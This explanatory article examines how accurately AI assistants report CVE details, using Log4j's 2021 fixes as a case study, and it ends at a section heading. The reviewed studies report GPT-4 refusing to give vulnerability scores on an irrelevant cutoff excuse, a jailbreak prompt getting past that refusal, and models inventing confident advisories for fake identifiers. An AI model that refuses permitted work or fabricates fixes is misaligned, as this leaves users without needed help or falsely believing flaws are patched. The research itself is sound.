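# How accurate AI assistants are about known software vulnerabilities, affected versions and fixes

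## How vulnerabilities, affected versions and fixes are recorded

A known software vulnerability is a security flaw that has been made public and given a number in a shared catalogue. Tens of thousands of new ones appear each year. People who run or write software repeatedly need to find out what a number refers to, whether their installed version contains the flaw, and which release fixes it. Many now ask AI assistants (chatbots and coding tools built on large language models). Public databases hold most of the answers, so researchers can check an assistant's replies against them. Some of the assistants' mistakes also come from how those records work.

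### What a CVE number is

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, is a number that refers to an entry called a CVE record. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a program that began in 1999 and is maintained by the MITRE Corporation with US government sponsorship. MITRE assigns some of the numbers, and other organizations that the program authorizes as CVE Numbering Authorities assign the rest. The authority for a given flaw is often the company or project that makes the faulty product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a number, and require it to publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public.

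An identifier contains a year and a sequence number, and nothing about the flaw. Under the rules, an authority can take the year from the public disclosure, the publication of the record or the day it reserved the number, so it may not be the year in which the faulty code was written. The sequence number has four or more digits, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. In 2026 some already have six, such as CVE-2026-129512, which appears on *Security*, the Apache Software Foundation's page of flaws in its logging software. Sequence numbers do not follow the order of publication. In December 2021, CVE-2021-44832 came out two weeks after CVE-2021-45046, according to the dates given by Ubuntu, a Linux distribution.

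Readers have to know the flaw already or look it up, because the number in its identifier doesn't describe it. The format has no check digit, so a made-up identifier looks exactly like a real one.

The record for the number must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the flaw (unless the authority cannot yet determine it), a prose description and at least one public reference. It "should" also name the fixed versions, but this is not required, so a valid record can lack the information most users want. After publication, authorities also correct records, split one number into several, merge duplicates and reject numbers that turn out not to describe a vulnerability.

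### What the other databases add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new CVE record typically reaches the NVD within an hour. Analysts may then add a weakness category, a severity score, and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of standard metrics into a rating from 0 to 10. The metrics include whether an attack works over a network, how complicated it is, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's click, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVE-2021-44228 has the worst value on every metric and scores 10.0. In the current versions of the system, NIST labels scores of 9.0 and above as critical, 7.0 to 8.9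 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and 0.1 to 3.9 as low. The score doesn't show whether the copy on a user's server contains the flaw.

The NVD aimed to analyze every CVE until April 15, 2026, when NIST ended that policy after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its analysts now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order classes as critical. Other CVEs stay in the database with whatever information the numbering authority supplied. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the authority has supplied one.

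Most programs need packages written by other people, called dependencies. A developer who specifies one exact version of a dependency, such as log4j-core 2.17.1, has pinned it. The NVD identifies products by its own naming scheme, but developers need to find a package by its name in npm, PyPI or Maven, the registries for JavaScript, Python and Java packages. GitHub, the code-hosting company, maintains an advisory database. Its staff check each "reviewed" advisory and link it to a package by its registry name, with the range of released versions that contain the flaw and the earliest fixed version. "Unreviewed" advisories come straight from the NVD feed, and GitHub sends no automatic alerts for them. Every advisory also gets a GitHub identifier beginning with GHSA, so one flaw can have two identifiers.

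OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source packages, gathers advisories from GitHub and several other communities into a single format. The sample record in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* is for CVE-2022-27651, a flaw in the container tool Buildah. It lists the flaw as introduced in "0", which stands for the first version, and fixed in "1.25.0". Users can also send OSV a package name and version and get back all the known vulnerabilities in that version. This is more useful than a single CVE record for somebody deciding whether to keep an installed version, since a CVE record covers only one flaw.

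### Affected ranges, fixed releases and branches

The affected range is the set of versions that contain a vulnerability. It starts with the version that introduced the vulnerability and ends just before the fixed release, the first version without it. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) gives pseudocode for testing whether a user's version is affected. The test sorts the events in the range by version and starts with the user's version marked safe. It changes the mark to vulnerable if the user's version is at or above an "introduced" version, and back to safe if it is also at or above the "fixed" version that follows. The final mark is the result. For one Buildah vulnerability, fixed in 1.25.0, the test marks every earlier version vulnerable and 1.25.0 safe.

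Some records give the last version known to contain the flaw instead of a fixed release. A check against such a record treats every later version as safe, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw. For that reason, OSV prefers the "fixed" form in its quality rules. The same rules require that the versions in a range exist in the package's registry.

All this is easy when releases form a single sequence. But many projects maintain several release branches at once so that users who cannot move to the newest one still get fixes. Each branch then has its own fixed release.

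### Log4j in December 2021

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write their logs. CVE-2021-44228, disclosed in December 2021, let an attacker who could get chosen text into a log message make the program load code from a remote server and run it. Apache's older security page for Log4j lists versions 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 as affected and 2.15.0 as the first fix. The package index MvnRepository dates that release to December 10 on *log4j iostreams*, its page for one Log4j component.

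Three days later Apache released 2.16.0. The fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete, because attacks still worked under certain non-default settings. The remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2021-45046. The CVE rules allow a new number in such cases but do not require one. Apache first rated the new flaw 3.7 and, in a statement that month, still described it as a denial of service, an attack that only stops the program from working. Security experts then found ways to use it to leak information and run code, and the score rose to 9.0.

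*Apache Log4j 2.17.0 Released* (Goers, 2021) announced the next version on December 18. That version fixed a third flaw, in which crafted input makes the library recurse endlessly until the program crashes. Version 2.17.1 followed on December 27 and fixed a fourth flaw, which lets an attacker who can already edit the logging configuration run code.

All four releases need Java 8 or later. Java 7 users depended on the 2.12 branch. Apache's *Changes* shows that this branch had no releases between August 2019 and December 14, 2021, when 2.12.2 appeared. Those users therefore had workarounds but no fixed release for four days after 2.15.0 came out. Java 6 had a third branch, 2.3.

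| CVE identifier | CVSS score | Fixed release, Java 8 | Fixed release, Java 7 | Fixed release, Java 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | 10.0 | 2.15.0 (December 10) | 2.12.2 (December 14) | 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2021-45046 | 9.0, at first 3.7 | 2.16.0 (December 13) | 2.12.2 (December 14) | 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2021-45105 | 5.9 | 2.17.0 (December 18) | 2.12.3 | 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 6.6 | 2.17.1 (December 27) | 2.12.4 (December 28) | 2.3.2 |

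The versions in the table follow the older security page. The newer page differs in places, and for CVE-2021-44832, Apache's *RELEASE NOTES* for version 2.12.4 support the older page.

When software has several branches, a higher version number is not necessarily safer. Version 2.12.4 contains none of the four flaws, but 2.16.0 contains two. On its newer page, Apache lists a separate range of versions vulnerable to CVE-2021-44228 for each of three branches: from 2.0-beta9 to before 2.3.1 for Java 6, from 2.4 to before 2.12.2 for Java 7, and from 2.13.0 to before 2.15.0 for Java 8. Versions 2.12.1 and 2.13.0 are therefore vulnerable, but 2.12.2, which lies between them, is not. The package also matters, because all four flaws are in log4j-core and a program that uses only log4j-api does not contain them.

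Upgrading to 2.15.0 was good advice from December 10, 2021, until December 13 or 14. Apache now marks the release "not recommended" on its older page. Yet on the newer page, as it stood in staging in November 2026, Apache still advises Java 8 users to upgrade to 2.15.0 in the entry for CVE-2021-44228. The entry is correct for that one CVE, because 2.15.0 is the first Java 8 release that Apache counts as fixed for it. But it is poor advice, because 2.15.0 still has the other three flaws, and people who ask which release fixes a CVE usually want to know which release they should run.

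Version 2.17.1 is no longer the right answer either, because it falls within the affected range of CVE-2025-68161, a medium-severity flaw in how Log4j checks the identity of a server it sends logs to. Apache fixed the flaw in 2.25.3, found the fix incomplete, and issued another CVE number and another release, 2.25.4.

### Answering from memory and by lookup

A language model is a very large set of numerical values. Training on a large body of text adjusts these values so that the model predicts what comes next in a passage. When a model answers from memory, it builds its reply piece by piece from those values alone, without consulting the NVD. Thousands of texts discuss CVE-2021-44228, the Log4j flaw, while a flaw in an obscure plugin may appear in only one or two. The model can answer equally fluently in both cases, and it can write "2.14.2" as easily as "2.14.1", although Apache went straight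 from Log4j 2.14.1 to 2.15.0.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Training doesn't cover vulnerabilities that became public after the cutoff, and it may cover a fix but not the later release that replaced it. A model whose training data ended on December 12, 2021 could have learned only that Log4j 2.15.0 was the fix. A model with a later cutoff can still give that outdated answer, even if its training data includes the correction, because much of what people wrote that week is still online and probably still ends up in training data.

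Lookup means giving the model current records through a web search, a database tool or text in the prompt. The model's training cutoff then matters much less, and accuracy depends on whether the assistant searched, which record it found and whether it read the affected version range correctly. An assistant that fetches only the CVE-2021-44228 entry from Apache's newer page will report 2.15.0 as the fixed version.

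### Seven kinds of error

"Wrong" can mean quite different things here. Log4j supplies an example of nearly every kind:

- An invented identifier, which has the right form but no CVE record behind it.
- A real identifier with the wrong content, as when an assistant describes CVE-2021-44832 as the endless-recursion flaw.
- A wrong range. An assistant might tell a user of 2.12.4 that CVE-2021-44228 affects them, on the ground that 2.12.4 is lower than 2.15.0.
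- A fabricated version, such as 2.14.2. A check against the package registry catches this one at once.
- A real but vulnerable version. Version 2.13.3 exists, but it was never a fix for any of the four flaws.
- An answer that was once right, such as 2.15.0 and by now 2.17.1.
- A missing warning. A developer asks for help with a Java project, and the assistant pins log4j-core 2.14.1 without a word about its vulnerabilities.

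An assistant can also decline, saying that it does not know. That leaves the user without an answer, but also without a false one.

Old training data readily explains answers that were once right and missing warnings about flaws that became public after the training cutoff. It explains other errors less well, such as when an assistant names a version that was never published, since that version didn't exist before the cutoff either.

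## Whether models can recall what a CVE number refers to

Models have given many wrong answers about vulnerabilities that became public years before their training cutoff, and old training data cannot explain these errors. In 2023 McClanahan, Elder and colleagues, in *When ChatGPT Meets Vulnerability Management*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how to mitigate each of 72 vulnerabilities published between 2016 and 2018. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, yet it described the wrong vulnerability in 66 cases. Much of the difficulty is that a CVE number is an arbitrary label, so nobody can work out the flaw from the number.

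### An arbitrary label

A model can recall what a CVE number refers to only if it has stored the pairing of that number and its flaw. Arithmetic and explaining how SQL injection works are different, because the training text contains many examples of one pattern and the model can apply that pattern to a new case.

A model would have to store a great many pairings of CVE numbers and flaws. *HackerSignal* (2026), a collection of security texts for research, contains 340,536 descriptions from the NVD. People pay attention to very few of these flaws. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which covers prompts that people typed into a security tool, counts 47,904 mentions of CVE-2019-11248, a flaw in the server software Kubernetes, more than twelve times as many as for CVE-2022-0543, which also made the top ten. Prompts are not training text, but writing about CVEs on the web is probably just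 as lopsided. For most CVEs, the web may contain little beyond the record itself and copies of it.

Writers also discuss flaws without giving their CVE numbers. Many people call the first Log4j flaw Log4Shell, but in *HackerSignal*, searches for that name failed because the NVD entry uses only formal identifiers. The same project tested search programs on 1,964 hacker forum posts that cite a CVE. It removed the number from each post, and the programs had to find the right description among all 340,536. The best program scored 0.078 on a scale where 1 means the right description always comes first. The top score on queries from more formal sources was 0.711. A model can therefore read a lot about a flaw without getting much help in linking its number to its official description.

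### Why models get arbitrary facts wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such errors statistically. For their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. CVE numbers are like birthdays in that a model cannot work them out from other information.

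The argument starts with base models, which come from the first stage of training, where a model learns to match the mix of statements in a huge body of text. Any base model can also be used to classify statements as true or false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier can do well on facts that follow a pattern, but it can do no better than guessing on arbitrary facts that are missing from the training text, so the model will produce falsehoods about them.

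The paper uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many of the facts that people ask about are missing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample did not contain.

Suppose the training text holds one million statements that pair a CVE number with its flaw, and 200,000 of them concern a number that occurs nowhere else. (Both figures are made up.) The seen-once share is 20%. If users' questions are spread over CVEs in the same way as the training text, about one question in five will concern a CVE that the model never met. Any answer it gives to such a question will almost certainly be wrong. The theorem itself is somewhat looser:

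err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the rate of false answers, s is the seen-once share, E is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and it is typically small in base models. For descriptions of flaws, E is so large that the second term is negligible. With N at one million, the third term is about 0.118, so the theorem implies false answers to at least roughly 8% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model with accurate probabilities can keep the rate to about 21%. As N grows, both limits approach 20%.

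This error rate is an average over all questions, so famous CVEs pull it down. Models would do much worse on questions about obscure plugins. They should do much better on a question about CVE-2021-44228, because Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a base model to err on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023).

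For real CVEs, the theory is a better guide to where errors will occur than to how many there will be. Many websites mirror CVE records, but developers often remove duplicates before training, so even the share of CVEs that appear only once in the training data is hard to estimate. Miao and Kearns (2025) also found, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, that when Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound is treated as an exact formula, its coefficients vary a lot with the model and the data.

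It also does not make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Developers can train a base model further so that it declines when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. They propose that each question state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the same guess loses eight points on average, so the model scores better by declining. The arithmetic is sound, though three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in placing part of the blame on test designers.

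### Four systems in 2023

McClanahan and colleagues at the University of Arkansas found all of this in early models. They tested GPT-3 (text-babbage-001, which OpenAI has since withdrawn), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 but could search the web. Their main test used 540 CVEs, the first 15 published in each month from January 2016 to December 2018. The models' earliest training cutoff was October 2019, so each model's training data could have included all 540.

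The researchers asked for each CVE's CVSS score, CVSS vector and affected products, using the same wording every time. The vector is the string of eight metric values that determines the score. They had wanted the products in the NVD's naming scheme, but no system managed to use it, so they counted pairs of vendor and product instead. The table shows how many answers out of 540 matched the NVD exactly.

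| System | CVSS score | CVSS vector | All affected products and no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 26 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 0 (declined all) | 10 | 0 (declined all) |
| Bing with GPT-4 | 528 | 35 | 471 |

Even GPT-3.5's 62 correct scores probably overstate how much it had memorized. It answered 7.5 for 72% of the CVEs, and GPT-3 answered 6.8 for 45%. There are only 101 possible scores, so a model that keeps repeating a common one will sometimes be right by luck. Product names are much harder to guess. GPT-3.5 named all the correct products for 4 CVEs and some of them for another 6. For 527 CVEs, every product it named was wrong.

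The caution GPT-4 shows in the table depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked for a score, it replied every time that its training data ended in September 2021, that it could not provide real-time data and that the user should check the NVD. Checking the NVD was good advice, but the training cutoff was irrelevant to CVEs from 2016 to 2018. When they asked for the vector, which contains the same information in more detail, GPT-4 gave a well-formed but wrong one for 282 of the same CVEs. When they used a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, it supplied scores that it described as fictional, and 7 of them were right.

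McClanahan and colleagues asked GPT-4 "How do I mitigate [CVE]?" for 72 CVEs, the first two of each month, and checked every answer by hand. GPT-4 answered without any caution, but none of its answers would have helped anyone fix the flaw they asked about. It identified the right vulnerability in 6 cases, and in those it gave only general advice, such as using a web application firewall. It called CVE-2016-1717, a flaw in the disk-image component of Apple's operating systems, a Linux kernel vulnerability and explained how to protect Linux. The researchers point out that someone who followed those instructions would wrongly believe the problem was solved.

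Bing also failed often on mitigation, but in a safer way, because it invented nothing. Of the 72 CVEs, it said it could find no information on 16 and described the other 56 correctly. Among those 56, it named the right version to update to for 21, told the user to update without naming a version for 17, and reported finding no mitigation for 18. Fewer than a third of its answers were therefore both specific and correct. When asked about available exploits, Bing identified 42 of the 72 vulnerabilities and missed known exploits for 8, but never reported an exploit that did not exist. GPT-4 went back to declining to answer when asked about exploits.

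Search also left errors in the larger test, where Bing gave the right score for 528 CVEs but the right vector for only 35. Perhaps the pages it found often showed only the score, and the model filled in the vector from memory.

The last part of the study depended little on the models' memory. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 documents about 20 CVEs, told it to use nothing else, and asked for a summary with the vendor, product, versions, type of flaw and mitigation. They repeated this three times for each CVE with each of two sets of documents, which made 300 facts to grade per set. GPT-3.5 got 99.67% of the facts right with pages found through Google and 97.33% with the NVD page and the advisories it links to. GPT-4 did slightly better on the ten CVEs it was given. When the researchers removed the list of required facts from the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 95% and 94%, and it invented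 some details.

A model that could name the affected products from memory for only 4 of 540 CVEs extracted them almost without error from a page that listed them. However, the researchers had chosen the pages, and later studies of lookup show that finding the right record is a separate difficulty. Six of GPT-3.5's nine mistakes with the full prompt involved versions.

One limit of the study is that it took the first 15 CVEs of each month it covered, regardless of how well known they were, so many were ones that few people had written about. A sample of the CVEs that people ask about most would probably have produced better results. The study also used fixed wording for its questions, and GPT-4 might have declined more or less often with different phrasing.

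### Plausible advisories for numbers that do not exist

McClanahan and colleagues used only real identifiers, while Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) also used invented ones in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. Between April and June 2024, they gave ChatGPT 100 real identifiers, drawn at random from GitHub's advisory database, and 100 fake ones. They generated the fake identifiers in the right format with a script and made sure that none was in the NVD. For each identifier, they asked ChatGPT for a security advisory with a title, affected product and version, severity, weakness category, publication date and description.

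The researchers rated 96% of the advisories for real identifiers and 97% of those for fake ones "reliable", a misleading term because it meant only that a reader might believe the advisory. An advisory failed only if it seemed implausible or contradicted itself, for instance by giving a publication year that did not match the identifier. When the researchers compared the advisories for real identifiers with the true records, none was close. They classed 95% as totally different, 3% as quite different and 2% as somewhat different. Readers therefore could not judge from an advisory's plausibility whether it was true, or even whether the vulnerability existed.

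One person made all these judgments. This matters more for "reliable", which is subjective, than for the comparison with the true records, where the result is so lopsided that a second rater could hardly have changed it.

A bigger problem is that the prompt told ChatGPT to "return label only without other text", so a model that followed the instructions could not say that it did not recognize the number. The 97% shows that ChatGPT would give a label for a fake identifier, but not how often it would have invented a flaw for somebody who asked what the number was.

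In a separate step, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each fake identifier was real or fake, and it flagged none of the 100. The paper doesn't give the prompt for this step, so it is unclear whether "I'm not sure" was an acceptable answer. It also doesn't name the model version. In those months, "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or, from May, GPT-4o, so the results can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, the share of descriptions that were totally wrong, 95%, is similar to GPT-4's result of 66 out of 72 a year earlier.

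Abdullah and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving ChatGPT the text of an advisory and asking for the identifier. With the 100 true advisories, it was right 94% of the time. This may not show that it had memorized the pairings, because the sample advisory in the paper has a field that contains the CVE identifier, and the paper does not mention removing it. If the field stayed in, ChatGPT only had to copy the answer. Even without that field, an advisory names the product and often the versions and the faulty function, which are much better cues than a bare number.

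When the researchers gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for the 100 real identifiers, it returned the original identifier only once. This was largely to be expected, because nearly all of those advisories described something other than the real flaw. The result does show that ChatGPT had no stable false beliefs about these CVEs, but made up descriptions when prompted.

### Why it is not enough that the identifier exists

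Checking whether a CVE number exists catches many invented ones, but not all. Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 100 advisories that it had written for fake identifiers and asked which CVE each described. Of the numbers it supplied, 90 were not in the database. The other 10 belonged to real records, so they would have passed the check even though ChatGPT had made up the flaws in the advisories.

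Ten in a hundred is roughly what random guessing would give. A year between 1999 and 2026 and a number of up to five digits allow about 2.8 million combinations. *HackerSignal* has 340,536 descriptions, so a combination picked at random has about a one-in-eight chance of belonging to a real record. The odds are better for recent years, which have tens of thousands of records each. The check gets weaker every year because more of the possible numbers are taken.

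Checking that a CVE number exists doesn't help when the user supplies the number, which is the usual case for somebody who has seen a CVE in a scan report or a news story. All 72 identifiers in the 2023 mitigation test existed, so an existence check would have passed every answer, including the 66 in which GPT-4 attached the wrong vulnerability to the identifier. To catch such mistakes, a person or a program has to open the record and compare its product and description with what the assistant wrote. The record itself may also be wrong. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* describes CVE-2026-51302, a record for a SQLite flaw with a severity of 10.0 that turned out not to exist.

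### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated either study in the same form on the leading models of 2026. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes checking answers from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 for fabricated CVEs, but reports no results. *HalluCVE* comes closer. It tests five models on 1,000 CVEs from 2022 to 2026 and finds that fabrication is widespread, especially for vulnerabilities newer than the training data. Other recent work measures something slightly different.

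Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, asked three fairly small open models (Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.2-3B) how an attacker could exploit 500 severe CVEs, identified only by number. The sample had 50 CVEs for each year from 2016 to 2025. They mention frequent hallucinations but give no accuracy rate, because they wanted to measure how far an answer draws on supplied text. For example, CVE-2024-5756 is a flaw in a WordPress plugin for email newsletters that lets attackers extract data from the site's database. Answering from memory, Gemma wrongly described it as a flaw in VMware ESXi, a program for running virtual machines, and gave a fluent, specific account of how an attacker could send a crafted request to one of its network services.

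Fayyazi and colleagues also gave each model the description of a different CVE, labeled with the number they were asking about. By their measure, the models relied on the wrong description about as much as on the right one. For CVE-2024-5756, Gemma's answer followed a text about another WordPress plugin. They conclude that language models do not distinguish individual CVEs. That is a little too strong, since developers train models to use the text they receive, and a model might do so even if it had stored something different. But the experiment gives no sign that the models recall CVEs well enough to override a false description.

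Two other studies test whether models can identify a CVE number from the flaw. In *OmniVul*, Kandalam, Duong and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the faulty code from the Linux kernel, with file names and the expected misbehavior, and asked for the CVE identifier. The test set had 400 CVEs. This table gives the percentage of cases in which, without web search, the right identifier was the model's first guess or among its first five.

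| Model | First guess right | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.29% | 22.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.55% | 5.84% |
| GPT-4o | 2.79% | 5.84% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.46% | 2.93% |
| Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% |

Web search raised the first-guess figures to between 43% and 51%. The kernel is a hard case because it has so many CVEs that recognizing the product does little to narrow the choice. Kandalam and colleagues collected 9,379 from the NVD for Linux alone. But the models were given far more information than a bare number, and most of them still almost never produced the right identifier from memory.

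The most recent figures come from *CheckerBench* (2026), published in October, which gives models the patch that fixed a vulnerability and has them write a program to detect the flaw. To find out whether the models already knew the vulnerabilities, *CheckerBench* also measured how often they could give the exact CVE identifier on 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did so 10% of the time, and the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%. When identifying names were replaced with others that kept the meaning, both fell to 1%. The exact rates are rough because there were only 100 tasks, but the drop is consistent with the models having relied on particular names to recall the identifiers, with almost no help from the nature of the flaw.

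These results show that models much stronger than those of 2023 still rarely produce a CVE identifier from memory, even when given the code. They don't establish how often a current model gives the right description for a CVE number, because a pairing may well have appeared in its training data often enough for it to recall the description from the number but not the number from the description.

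A model may recall that a product had vulnerabilities without recalling their CVE numbers. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for known flaws in running applications, first with the software's name and other identifying details hidden and then with them visible. Across 20 vulnerabilities, revealing these details raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. In 31.3% of the attempts with visible names, the agents referred to concrete prior knowledge of the software. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and examining the log-management program Graylog, noted that there might be known authorization bypasses and wrote the identifier as "CVE-2024-XXXX", an appropriate placeholder because it can't be mistaken for a real CVE number.

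## What models say about vulnerabilities newer than their training data

A model cannot recall a vulnerability that became public after its training data ended. If it also cannot look the vulnerability up, the only correct answer is that it has no information about it. Some models nearly always give that answer, while others nearly always make something up. How often the problem arises depends on three easily confused dates.

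### Three dates

The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which are both June 2026 for this model.

A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it knows a subject well in practice. It varies by subject and is often earlier than the stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term in *Dated Data* (2024). They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's text each of several open models predicted best. One model, RedPajama, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data but predicted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons. New web crawls pick up a lot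 of old text, and deduplication programs miss copies that differ slightly, so outdated versions can outnumber the current one.

With *New York Times* articles, which seldom change after publication, the effective cutoff matched the stated one. CVE records resemble both kinds of text, because new ones appear every day and authorities keep revising old ones. A model may therefore have learned an early version of a CVE's details, such as Apache's first severity score of 3.7 for CVE-2021-45046, which later rose to 9.0. CVEs from the last weeks before a cutoff are probably also hard to recall, because few people had written about them yet.

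The third date is the day the user asks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with training data up to January, so the model was already more than four months behind. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company will not retire it before June 9, 2027. Any program that still relies on the model then will be using training data more than sixteen months old.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, compared models' stated training cutoffs with measured ones. They asked each model for its cutoff, and they asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. The table shows six of the models, with the share of questions about events after its last drop that each declined to answer.

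| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Measured drops | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |
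| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is therefore about when the model's knowledge ended, but its scores first dropped almost two years earlier. Part of that first drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge, since the model declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period and may have known some of the answers. All the questions were about news, so the dates for CVEs could differ. The cutoff dates that the models gave for themselves are the least reliable, and are too early in every row.

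### How many vulnerabilities fall in the gap

CVEs are coming out at an increasing rate, so the number that a model has missed grows faster as the model ages. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by the afternoon of November 13. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 it had for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, shows 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026. If CVE.ICU and Zero Day Clock count in the same way, about 39,800 CVEs appeared between the start of September and November 14. That is roughly 540 a day, compared with 240 a day earlier in the year and 130 a day in 2025.

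If a user asks a question on November 14, 2026, and the model's cutoff was six months earlier, its training data lacks about 65,000 CVEs, more than were published in all of 2025. That total consists of 39,800 published since the start of September and about 25,300 from the three and a half months before. If the cutoff was twelve months before the question, the training data lacks about 104,000 CVEs, made up of all 97,664 published so far in 2026 and about 6,300 from the end of 2025.

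The same arithmetic gives rough figures for particular models, if their knowledge really extends to the end of the stated month. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

| Model | Stated cutoff | Gap on November 14, 2026 | CVEs published in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 4½ months | 54,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 6½ months | 69,000 |
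| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 15½ months | 118,000 |

Anthropic also gives June 2026 as the training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, so the newer model's training data lacks just as many vulnerabilities. At the autumn's pace, that number grows by almost 3,800 a week.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, according to a VulnCheck figure cited by Cornelißen, which would be around 900 of the 65,000. Some of the growth comes from the CVE Program allowing more organizations to issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock. But Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching for flaws with AI, and they have no obvious reason to stop.

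The gap also affects people who never mention a CVE number. A model trained before the last year of vulnerabilities was published may write code that uses an old software version, or advise a user to stay on the installed one, because its training data contained no reports of problems with that version.

### Invented answers after the cutoff

*HalluCVE* (2026) is the most direct test of how models answer questions about CVEs published after their training cutoffs. The five models it tested invented answers in up to 100% of these cases and often sounded confident when they should have declined to answer.

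The study also gives each model a "Hallucination Index", for which the averages ran from 0.480 to 0.820. The index combines four signals:

- Entailment: a language program judges whether the model's statement follows from a reference text.
- Lexical alignment: a comparison of the words and facts in the answer with those in the reference.
- Self-reflection: a language model acts as judge and reviews the answer.
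- Consensus: a measure of how far the answers of the different models diverge.

The index blends four signals on different scales, so a value of 0.480 does not mean that 48% of the answers were false, and different weights would give other values and perhaps another ranking. Each signal can also be wrong. Lexical alignment gives low scores to correct answers in unusual words and can give high scores to false ones that use stock phrases such as "allows remote attackers to execute arbitrary code". An entailment program may miss a single wrong digit in a version number, an error that matters to somebody choosing an upgrade. A judge that relies on its own memory has no more information about a new CVE than the model it is judging. The consensus signal penalizes a model that gives the only correct answer, and it misses mistakes that all the models share. Declining to answer needs special treatment,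 because "I don't know" neither follows from a CVE record nor resembles one, and a careless scoring rule would count it as a hallucination.

The index is therefore useful for rough comparisons between models, but it is a poor guide to how often a user should expect a false answer. The 100% figure is easier to believe, because any specific details a model gives about a CVE absent from its training data are almost certain to be wrong, and such errors are easy to identify. But that figure is the top of a range, and other models or differently worded prompts might produce much less invention, as GPT-4's inconsistent caution in 2023 suggests.

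### A study that found better results after the cutoff

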